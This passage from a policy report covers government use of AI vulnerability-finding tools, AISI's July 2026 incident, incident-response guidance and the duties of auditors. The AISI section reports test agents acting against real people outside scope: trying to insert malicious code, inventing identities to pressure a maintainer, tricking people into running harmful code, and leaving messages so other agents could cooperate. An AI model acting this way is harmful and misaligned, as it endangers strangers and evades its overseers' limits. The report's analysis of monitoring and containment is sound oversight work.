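The table also doesn't help with attackers who don't care which organisation they get into. With $50,000, an attacker could try 1,000 organisations once each with the open-weight model and expect 100 successes. The same money would pay for 125 attempts with the restricted model and about 75 successes. Keeping the best model from criminals does little against this kind of crime, and basic measures such as using strong passwords and installing software updates promptly do much more.

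Restricting access to the strongest models helps most when weaker models can't do the job at any price. For example, spending ten times as much on Kimi K3 might still have produced no Chrome exploits. Until an open-weight model can write them, attackers without access to a stronger model have to find another method of attack or hire an expert. This protects users of popular, well-defended software, but its makers need to strengthen it before open-weight models can write such exploits.

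The deadline is short enough that the speed of repair matters as much as who gets access. Glasswing's original funding was mostly for using the model, with up to $100 million offered in credits, while Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Companies with their own engineers could use the credits to find and fix flaws, but volunteer maintainers mostly got longer lists of flaws. In the next such programme, a developer could protect more people by spending less on searches and paying more maintainers to check the reports and fix the flaws.

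## What must a public agency control when it runs these tools?

A public agency has to limit what an AI tool can reach, because instructions alone may not keep the tool within bounds. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing acted against strangers on the internet for up to three days before staff noticed, even though testing such models is AISI's job. A few weeks earlier, nine British government organisations had reported using similar models to find hundreds of weaknesses in public code, with no sign of an accident. Their models had less opportunity to do harm, and people checked the results. US agencies have adopted the same kind of tool, but there is little public evidence of the rules they follow.

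### How US agencies came to use Mythos

Nearly all the evidence about federal use of Mythos Preview comes from unnamed sources. Citing two of them, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to the model, though some other agencies did. CISA is the main US agency for defending civilian networks, including those of infrastructure such as banks and power plants.

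The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly one of the agencies with access to Mythos and was using it despite a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, reports that Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and a judge blocked that decision in March.

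Civilian agencies were unsure what they were allowed to do. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, that agencies' technology leaders had no clear direction on how to get Mythos or use it on their networks. A week later, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA had received full access around the time of the first report, but still had no clear guidance. The second story relied on a US official and one other person, according to Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool*.

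Three people told Reuters that by 6 July CISA was using Mythos to scan government code for flaws. One said CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which carries out security assessments and hacking exercises across government, was doing the work. Two said the team had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters couldn't establish how much code the team had scanned or how serious the flaws were, according to Insurance Journal, and neither CISA nor Anthropic confirmed the account. If this account is right, CISA began scanning within about four weeks of getting the model. That is quick for a government agency, but outsiders can't tell whether CISA decided beforehand who would check and fix the flaws it found.

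Agencies have other suppliers. *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that selected agencies and partners could preview MDASH, which uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them. The availability of a preview does not show that any agency had used the tool on its own systems.

### Nine organisations and a month of searching

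Britain has published much more about its own trial. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which the NCSC and the science ministry run, organised the sessions that produced 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens. Teams met in person every week for a month to search the government's public source code.

Starting with public code avoided one of the hardest problems, which is clearing code to be sent to an AI developer. Departments had already vetted this code before publishing it, so it needed little further review. But attackers can read public code too, and the tokens cost about £1,440 per organisation, which would hardly have deterred an attacker from running the same search. GC3 found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

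The teams built their own tools. One team passed each codebase through six AI stages, each of which challenged the one before. In one case, the AI lowered a finding's severity after discovering a backup protection. A team member still checked every line of the results. Another team ran ordinary scanners first and gave the model their output as leads. A third turned lessons from an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions, so that different people would search the same way.

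In its case study, the UK government concludes that this structure mattered more than the choice of model, and that many of the better models were about equally good at scanning code. The study includes no scores, but the finding is encouraging for agencies worried about depending on one supplier. In June, a government order cut off Anthropic's customers from its two most advanced models for 19 days. An agency with a good process could have switched to another model.

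According to the case study, departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and gave priority to critical and high-risk ones that they judged exploitable, but GC3 doesn't give a total for repairs. The case study therefore supports a narrower claim than Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, which reports that the government found and patched "hundreds of vulnerabilities".

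GC3 also leaves out the cost of staff time. If each organisation had sent one person for one day a week over four weeks, that would have been 36 working days. At more than £361 a day, their time would have cost more than the tokens. The actual staff time was probably much higher, since the teams also built tools and checked the findings.

GC3 planned a second phase with more departments and with code that isn't public. By 1 December, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026), the government had found flaws in 18 departments, apparently through this larger trial. The average had risen from about 45 findings per organisation to 72. Teams may have searched for longer or used better models, so the increase doesn't show that the newly searched software was worse. Each department still has more findings to check, and non-public code needs more care before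 anyone sends it to a supplier.

### Is it worth searching at all?

The NCSC published *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* on 11 May 2026. It advises organisations to begin by asking what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to achieve it, according to Digital Watch's summary, *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

The NCSC warns that finding flaws could make security worse if nobody has a process for ranking and fixing them. This can easily happen if the engineers who sort the AI's reports also install updates, because known flaws stay open while they investigate new ones. A long list of unfixed flaws is also useful to anyone who steals it.

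For most organisations, the NCSC considers patching known flaws and controlling access more important than looking for new flaws. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received official identifiers in 2025. That year, CISA added about 400 flaws to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to use, roughly one for every 100 identified. Attackers had used only about 40 of the 400 before they became public, or one for every 1,000 identified. The catalogue misses some attacks, and AI has since made exploits for patched flaws much cheaper to write, but this strengthens the NCSC's advice because it makes prompt patching more urgent.

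An organisation should know whether the model can reach live systems, what permissions it has, and whether it runs in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems). If a supplier runs the model, the organisation should also find out how long the supplier keeps its data and which country's laws apply. The NCSC recommends starting with systems that outsiders can reach, and having both AI and people verify the results.

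The NCSC also advises organisations to invest in staff as well as tools, because it expects AI to help security staff work faster rather than replace them. GC3's experience supports this for now, since its best findings still relied heavily on experts who could divide up the problem and supply the wider context.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

AISI's accident happened during a routine exercise to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

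In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. Agents also tried to trick other people into running harmful code. One agent left messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and used what it had left.

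Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. The project's maintainer rejected the code, AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break into AISI's own systems. Still, AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than on a technical barrier.

Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often an agency would have the same trouble. Most of the out-of-scope actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents built on the work of others, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, and the publicly sold models have their filters switched on.

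On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test machines through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the agents' behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Such monitoring might have caught the problem much earlier.

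The agents' instructions didn't forbid them to use the internet against real people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need such a rule. Some agents also wrongly concluded that they couldn't finish the task without going out of scope. But others went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so better instructions would probably have reduced the problem without removing it.

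AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it concedes that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. An agency could easily make the same mistake if it approves a tool in January and doesn't reassess it when the supplier installs a stronger model in June.

AISI planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that measures models' time horizons, and was still settling the scope when it published its account. The review matters because AISI investigated its own mistakes. It has been unusually open about what went wrong, but its count of 19 actions depends on its own search of the records. AISI was also still unsure about when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

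On 12 October the British government announced that it would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI also promised wider use of advanced AI in the government's own cyber defences and argued that the government can't rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their models (Narayan, 2026). After July, the same reasoning applies to a government body that tests those models.

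### The October 2026 guidance in the United States

AISI wasn't alone. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed incidents that summer in which models under test had hacked real organisations. Some of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands more.

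In response, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) in October as voluntary advice. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them. They use "super intelligence" for what most people call advanced AI.

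The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, even implicit ones. AISI's agents would therefore meet the definition even though nobody had explicitly forbidden what they did. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. The agencies want organisations to set criteria for recognising both.

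If an attacker tricks an AI agent into doing something, that doesn't count as a control incident, because someone did instruct the agent. This distinction could confuse an agency that scans outsiders' code. If a criminal hides instructions in the code and the agent obeys them, the agency has an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which may go to a different team under different rules. Staff who see an agent misbehave won't know at first which kind of incident it is, so they need one procedure for stopping the agent that works for both.

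Much of the technical advice is ordinary security practice, applied more strictly. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to give agents only the access they need, restrict them to approved network addresses where possible, and discard infrastructure after one use. They also advise assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit any mistakes in the set-up. Organisations should have both people and AI test the controls before relying on them, but should use AI for these tests only where it couldn't harm critical systems if it went out of scope.

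The advice on independent auditors is more contentious. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their agents during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. According to Johnson, critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research groups, including METR, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. Both kinds of reviewer are useful, since security firms know how to investigate break-ins and groups like METR know how agents behave.

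Six agencies from five countries had already published advice for organisations that adopt AI agents in their everyday work. CISA (2026) announced the guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, on 1 May. According to GovCon Exec, it recommends giving agents more autonomy in stages and keeping people in charge of high-impact actions. Its central recommendation, as quoted by the technology vendor TinyFish, is to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An agency that adopted AI mainly to save money might find that hard to accept.

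### Who signs for the risk?

Unlike the October guidance, authorisation to operate is compulsory for US agencies. Before a federal system goes into use, a senior official reviews a description of the system and its safeguards, an assessment of whether the safeguards work, and a list of weaknesses that still need fixing. The official's signature makes one person answerable for the risk, but inspectors general have found agencies running systems without authorisation.

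The authorisation process suits ordinary software better than AI agents, whose behaviour can change substantially when a supplier updates the model. AISI tested two versions of a model, both called Mythos Preview, and the later one did better. An authorisation should therefore name the model version, the tools it can use and the networks it can reach, and lapse when any of these changes. This would mean more paperwork for agencies that want each new model immediately. They could reduce this work by approving the surrounding controls once and reassessing only the model.

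Authorising a tool doesn't give its users permission to attack somebody else's systems. Permission from one authority may not satisfy another, as the arrests of two testers in Iowa in 2019 showed. If CISA's team wants to do more than read another agency's code, it needs to establish who can approve the test and who will be responsible for any disruption.

Rules specific to AI add less than one might expect. The main White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21 (April 2025), requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who run it and provide human oversight. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

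A tool that reads a copy of some source code and reports possible flaws probably wouldn't meet that test, because engineers decide what to do next. An agent that can change settings on a hospital's network might meet it. The memorandum also excludes AI in national security systems, so it wouldn't cover much of the NSA's use. For many flaw-finding tools, the main compulsory check is therefore the ordinary security authorisation, and its value depends on whether the official asks the right questions about the tool.

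### Seven controls, in order

These rules and failures suggest seven controls, listed in the order an agency will need them. An agency that only scans a copy of its code can use simpler versions of some, but one that uses an agent to attack a running system needs all seven in full.

1. Write down the scope. The owner of every system involved should agree to the test in writing. The agent's instructions should name the systems it may touch and the actions it may not take, and tell it to stop and report if it can't finish within those limits. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone, and some of them believed they had no permitted way to succeed. Staff should therefore also check beforehand that the task is possible by the permitted route.

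2. Isolate the environment. The safest place to run an agent is a copy of the system without real data, such as AISI used to test its own research platform. Internet access should be off by default. AISI's agents had it so that they could fetch tools, but staff can usually install the tools in advance or allow a short list of addresses. Staff should delete the environment after each run, so that no agent can use what an earlier one left behind. All this makes a test less realistic. That is a real loss for an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, but a smaller one for an agency that just wants to find its own weaknesses.

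3. Limit the credentials. Official guidance that Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* describes recommends running the tool from an account with minimal permissions. A tool that only reads code doesn't need permission to change it, and any access should expire when the run ends. Since NIST, NSA and CISA expect agents to exploit mistakes in the set-up, staff should treat any password left in the environment as one that the agent has.

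4. Watch the agent as it works. AISI's general monitoring raised the alarm up to three days late. An agency may expect fewer problems because its models have their filters on, but many runs can add up to a large risk. If only one run in 1,000 went out of scope, a search with 1,000 runs, about the size of Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, would have a 63% chance of at least one such run. Nobody can read everything that many agents do, so an AI monitor will have to do most of the watching. It should be able to block forbidden actions immediately and alert a person, and the network's own limits should still hold if the monitor fails.

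5. Give someone the power to stop it. A named person on duty should be able to end every run without asking for approval, by cutting off the machines and not by asking the agent to stop. AISI managed this within an hour of its alert. Even an hour may be too long, since attackers using ARTEX sometimes went from choosing a target to having high-level access in under three. The agency should practise stopping a run before it needs to. Restarting should be a separate decision, which a senior official makes only after staff have found out what went wrong and confirmed that the agent can't do it again.

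6. Reserve staff for triage. GC3 found that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can check them. Its average of 45 findings per organisation doesn't sound like many, but at eight hours each they would take one person nine weeks. An agency should decide how many reports its engineers can check in a month and limit the search accordingly. Those engineers need to know the system well, as AISI found when it tested its own platform.

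7. Plan for repair and disclosure. Every confirmed flaw needs an owner and a deadline, and only people who need the list should be able to see it. If the flaw is in someone else's software, the agency has to tell them. In Britain, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *Vulnerability Reporting Service* accepts reports about other government systems when the finder can't reach the owner. The agency also needs a plan for telling outsiders about harm that its own agent causes, as AISI did when it contacted GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, and the other people affected. An agency that can't say who will make the repairs should spend its money on installing the updates it already has.

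## What are auditing bodies responsible for?

Auditing bodies check whether agencies control the AI tools they run and test whether agencies' defences can withstand an attack. An agency can pass one check and fail the other. In the United States, most of this work falls to inspectors general, independent officials who each audit one agency. Cheap AI tools could let auditors run test attacks on many more systems, but the audits published in 2026 suggest that some agencies haven't yet done the basic work of recording and approving the AI they already use.

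### What the law requires

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act, in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, requires every federal agency to have an independent evaluation of its information security each year. The agency's inspector general either carries out the evaluation or chooses an outside auditor to do it. The evaluation must assess the agency's policies and practices and test how well they work on "a representative subset" of its systems. The act doesn't require a simulated attack, so inspectors general can decide how extensive the testing should be.

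The rules differ for national security systems. The agency head chooses who evaluates them, and the White House budget office receives only a summary. These rules probably cover much of the NSA's reported use of Mythos Preview, so the public is likely to learn little about how well the NSA controls it.

The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* makes inspectors general responsible for auditing their agencies' programmes and operations, including any AI tools. They must follow standards set by the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO also reports to Congress on agencies' information security and may help inspectors general test it.

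The latest edition of the Yellow Book, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual (FISCAM) 2024 Revision* (2024) gives auditors a method for assessing whether security controls work in practice.

Britain's National Audit Office is more like GAO than an inspector general, because it works from outside the departments and reports to Parliament. The National Audit Act 1983 lets its head examine how economically, efficiently and effectively departments use their resources, which is enough to support an audit of an AI tool. But the act doesn't require a yearly security test. Other organizations, such as the companies in the NCSC's CHECK scheme, usually run the simulated attacks on British departments.

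### How well do agencies control their AI?

In May 2026 the Agriculture Department's Office of Inspector General reported that most of the department's AI had never received an authorisation to operate. Its report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, covers all 82 AI uses the department listed as operational. Of these, 73 (89%) had started without an authorisation and didn't appear in the department's security records. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, so only seven had both an authorisation and complete records.

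The inspectors also picked eight uses of AI that seemed likely to count as high-impact, and the department couldn't show that it had assessed any of them. It had met four of the seven federal AI requirements they checked, but it had not updated its policies for AI, written a policy on generative AI or put the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI in place. The inspectors concluded that the department had prioritized introducing AI over securing it.

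For this audit, the inspectors checked records. They didn't attack any of the tools or report a break-in. A tool may be safe without an authorisation, but no senior official had formally accepted the risk for 73 of the tools. The 82 uses cover AI of every kind, so the finding is only indirect evidence of how the department would handle a hacking tool.

The true number of unauthorised uses could be higher than 73, because the department compiled its list by asking staff once a year what AI they used. It agreed to add an AI checklist to all its technology purchases by the end of June 2026, and to set up a process for reviewing authorisations by the end of December.

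Auditors who rely on a purchasing checklist will probably miss some of the cheapest security tools, because an employee could download an open-weight model, or spend a modest sum on tokens, without a formal purchase. To find them, auditors should compare the official list of tools with network records and small payments.

Other inspectors general are examining how their departments govern AI. On 2 July 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced an audit of whether the department has set up proper governance for the AI it develops and uses, including controls on cybersecurity risk. *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states this objective but reports no findings. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the Energy Department's inspector general found no department-wide framework for governing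 AI and cybersecurity.

The yearly security evaluation may not fill the gap. Inspectors general use it to rate the maturity of an agency's security programme on 20 core measures and five supplemental ones (EPA OIG, 2026). Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) indicates that evaluations for 2026 still use measures dated April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview appeared. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that an agency can control an agent like Mythos Preview.

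For a hacking tool, an auditor could learn more by following a few runs from beginning to end. For each run, the agency should be able to produce the system owner's written consent, proof that the model was the version its official had authorised, a log of what the agent did, and a record of who checked the findings and repaired the flaws. Inspectors general don't have to audit this way, but an agency that can't produce these records probably doesn't have much control over the tool.

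### When the auditor is the attacker

Inspectors general were running cheap attacks on their own agencies before AI agents could help. In *Examining Ongoing Cybersecurity Threats Within the Department of the Interior*, Greenblatt (2023), then the department's inspector general, told Congress about a test of its passwords. Greenblatt's team spent less than $15,000 on a password-guessing system, which recovered the passwords of 18,174 of the department's 85,944 active accounts, or 21%.

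The equipment cost less than 83 cents for each password recovered, not counting the inspectors' time. The inspectors worked from the department's stored password data, which an outside attacker would first have had to steal. They recovered 13,924 passwords (77% of those recovered) in the first 90 minutes and the other 4,250 over the next eight weeks.

Of the accounts whose passwords the team recovered, 99.99% had a password that met the department's complexity rules. An auditor who only checked compliance with those rules would have found almost nothing wrong. The attack showed that the rules were out of date, which is the best argument for having auditors test defences as well as read policies.

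The inspectors took care to limit the risk. They agreed on rules of engagement with the department and waited 90 days before testing the data. By then every password in it should have expired, so a leak from the inspectors' system would have done little harm. But for 28% of the accounts they got into, the password hadn't been changed on time. The inspectors gave the department a list of the affected accounts so it could force a change.

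In an earlier test that cost even less, the inspectors built kits that fit in a backpack for less than $200 each, and used them from public areas to attack the department's wireless networks. The department has since carried out all 14 of the resulting recommendations.

Each of these kits did one kind of job. An AI agent can try many kinds of attack, so a small budget should now cover much more of an agency's network. This is an inference from the results at Stanford and elsewhere, because the inspectors general who described these tests didn't report using AI agents.

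Some simulated attacks mainly test how staff respond. In 2021 the Interior Department's staff noticed the inspectors' attacks, and the department repaired the weaknesses they confirmed. The inspector general was satisfied and closed the work with a short memorandum instead of a full report. At the Commerce Department, by contrast, a security centre hadn't set up its tools properly and didn't handle a simulated incident effectively, according to the department's inspector general in *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS’ Cybersecurity Incident Response Program*. If other inspectors general also write less about successful defences, the public record will make agencies look somewhat worse than they are.

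Auditors don't always need to carry out the attack themselves. In the 2024 audit of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, the auditors examined how managers had handled some earlier penetration test findings. They also ran their own vulnerability scans on some of the agency's systems, GSA OIG reports. This approach suits agencies that already pay for regular tests, where the main question is whether anyone acts on the results.

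### Why the public seldom sees the results

The Housing Department's inspector general replaced the text of every recommendation in its *FY24 FISMA Penetration Test Report* with a notice that the contents "would not be appropriate for public disclosure". The National Archives' inspector general issued a *Management Alert* about weaknesses found during penetration testing for its 2026 evaluation. The alert's public page gives little more than the title, so readers can tell that the test found vulnerabilities but not how many or how serious they were.

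The law requires agencies and evaluators to protect any information that could harm security if it became public. It also requires inspectors general to post their recommendations online within three days of sending the final version to the agency, except for information that other laws prohibit them from disclosing.

The Yellow Book also lets auditors leave computer security details out of a public report and send them only to the people who have to act on them. Under GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information*, auditors should generally disclose that they have omitted something and why, and consider whether the omission could distort the results or hide wrongdoing.

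A test at the Census Bureau shows how secrecy can make an audit hard to judge. After hackers exploited a known flaw at the bureau in January 2020, the Commerce Department's inspector general commissioned a red team to attack it. MeriTalk reports that the team took control of critical systems without being noticed. According to The Record's *Census Bureau disputes inspector general claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*, the team found 11 security weaknesses and sent fake emails from a Census address, but the bureau rejected the inspector general's description of the attack. The public report left out how the team had weakened the bureau's defences, so outsiders have no good way to judge that part of the test.

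AI probably strengthens the case for keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed. A vague description used to be of little use to anyone without the skill to fill in the missing steps, but AI agents can now do some of that work. The case for secrecy is weaker after the fix. Greenblatt's office gave the Interior Department its list of accounts in June 2021 and published its report in January 2023, when it could describe the passwords in detail.

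Withholding a whole report also hides facts that would be of little use to an attacker. An inspector general could publish how many systems were tested, how many serious flaws were found and how long repairs took, without saying where the flaws were. The Social Security Administration's inspector general used to restrict the distribution of sensitive reports but now removes only the sensitive details, according to the office's *Manage Human Capital*.

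### GAO's menu of options

GAO published a wider assessment of AI and cybersecurity on 20 November 2026, based on a literature review, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. It contains 16 policy options for legislators, agencies, standards bodies and companies. GAO calls them "a menu of alternatives", and adopting them is voluntary. An inspector general can fault an agency for ignoring the rule on authorisations, but not for failing to adopt one of GAO's options, unless the agency has made that option part of its own policy.

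One option is to validate the output of AI security tools before and during deployment. An agency that tested a tool on planted flaws before buying it could repeat the test after each change of model to see whether the tool had become worse. Another option is to keep autonomous AI out of consequential work until someone has certified it, but this would be hard because there are no agreed evaluation criteria.

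GAO also suggests requiring a person to authorise consequential actions that an AI tool initiates. During a penetration test, that might mean asking before the agent exploits a flaw on a live system. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the Agriculture Department whose view is that staff shortages could make this difficult. If an agent asked for approval 200 times a day and each request took five minutes to consider, the agency would need two people reviewing requests full time. It would have to limit the requirement to a few risky actions.

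Approval can also become automatic. In the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, people rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's suggestions. An auditor should therefore check how long officials spend on each request and how often they refuse, as well as whether their names are in the log.

An agency could also keep a fallback for critical security work in case an AI tool fails or becomes unavailable. GAO uses "fallback" to mean something predictable, such as software that follows fixed rules or a procedure that staff can carry out by hand. Another company's model wouldn't qualify, because it could also behave unpredictably. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows why an agency might want a fallback.

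A manual fallback works only if staff still know how to do the job. GAO's two workforce options are to maintain staff skills in current security practices and to strengthen staff expertise in AI. An agency that cut its security staff because a tool made them seem unnecessary would have trouble with both. Auditors could check whether staff can still do the job manually by asking the agency to run its fallback for a day.

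### What cheaper attacks would change for auditors

The most likely benefit for auditors is a more reliable picture of the whole agency. Suppose that 5% of a large agency's systems have a serious flaw. An auditor who tests 20 at random would expect to find one flawed system, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 25% for the true share. Testing 100 and finding five would narrow the interval to about 2% to 11%. Congress could hardly judge from the first result whether the agency has a problem, but would have a reasonable idea from the second.

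Auditors could also test more often. If a flaw appears at a random time between yearly tests, it will be six months old on average when the next test begins. With quarterly tests, the average falls to about six weeks. Short, frequent checks may be worthwhile, since the first 90 minutes of the password test produced most of the results.

But more tests would also produce more reports to check, and an auditor can't rely on a model's report as evidence for a finding. Checking 400 reports at eight hours each would take one person more than a year and a half.

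The auditor could check a random sample of 50 reports in 400 hours. If 45 of them were real, then probably about 310 to 390 of all 400 would be. That estimate is precise enough to judge how well the agency looks after its systems, but the agency would still have to find out which of the other 350 reports are real before it could make repairs. Cheap testing by auditors could therefore shift much of the work of checking to the engineers they are auditing.

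Following up every flaw separately would soon overwhelm an inspector general's office. The Interior Department's inspectors responded to 18,174 weak passwords with eight recommendations, such as requiring a second identity check and adopting better password rules. Auditors could treat flaws found by AI the same way, by looking for the practice that allowed each group of them. Even a short list of recommendations can take years to finish. The public page for the inspectors' report, *P@s$w0rds at the U.S. Department of the Interior*, still lists two recommendations as open.

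An auditor who uses an AI agent to attack systems takes on most of the duties of an agency that does the same. The rules of engagement have to name the permitted actions precisely, because an agent may try something no human tester would have considered. The inspector general's legal right to audit an agency probably doesn't extend to attacking a cloud company's servers, so the company may have to agree too. If the tool runs on a federal system, it will presumably need its own authorisation to operate. Without one, an inspector general would have less credibility when criticising an agency for running unauthorised AI.

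Containment is just as necessary for auditors. AISI's incident in July 2026 showed the need for it, and AISI has far more experience with these agents than they do. Auditors also have to protect what the agent finds. An outside firm that audits several agencies could end up with a list of unfixed flaws in all of them, and so could the AI company whose model it uses.

### Can an auditor use the agency's tool?

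Even a formally independent audit could be nearly worthless if the auditor uses the same AI tool as the agency. Suppose an agency's systems have 100 flaws, and the agency repairs the 70 that its tool finds. An auditor then runs a tool that also finds 70% of flaws. If the two tools miss flaws for unrelated reasons, the auditor should find about 21 of the remaining 30. If they miss the same flaws, the auditor will find none and may report that the agency is secure.

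The same model can find different flaws on different runs, so a second search with it would probably find something the first missed. But two products with different names may still share many blind spots because they run on the same model. Auditors should therefore ask which model a product uses before they treat it as a second opinion.

The Yellow Book's rules on independence don't specifically cover this problem. GAO's *Independence* deals mainly with people and organisations. It warns, for example, that auditors might not fairly judge a system they designed or set up. An inspector general's office that helped an agency choose and configure its AI tool would face this threat if it later audited the tool.

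Another threat arises when auditors do management's work. GAO's example is an auditor who prepares the agency's plan for correcting its faults. AI makes this easier to do by accident, because a tool that finds a flaw can often write a patch for it, and the auditor may be tempted to pass the patch on. If the agency installs it, the auditor will have to judge its own repair at the next audit. It would be safer for the auditor to report the flaw and let the agency's engineers decide how to fix it.

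Auditors also depend on whoever pays for the tool and controls access to it. GAO counts restrictions on an audit office's money or other resources as a possible source of undue influence. An inspector general who can use a strong model only through the agency's account could lose it after a critical report. A separate contract would reduce that risk, though the developer could still withdraw the model. Oversight funding can also be cut. MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration at one point cut off funding for the inspectors general's joint council and shut down the websites of at least 28 of their offices.

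In the standards, GAO suggests having another audit organisation repeat part of the work as a safeguard, which would also help with shared blind spots. For an AI test, the second team could use a different model, or human testers, on a small random sample of the same systems. GAO could do this for smaller inspectors general, since the law already lets it help them with testing. But if GAO gave every office the same tool, a flaw the tool couldn't detect might go unnoticed across the whole government.
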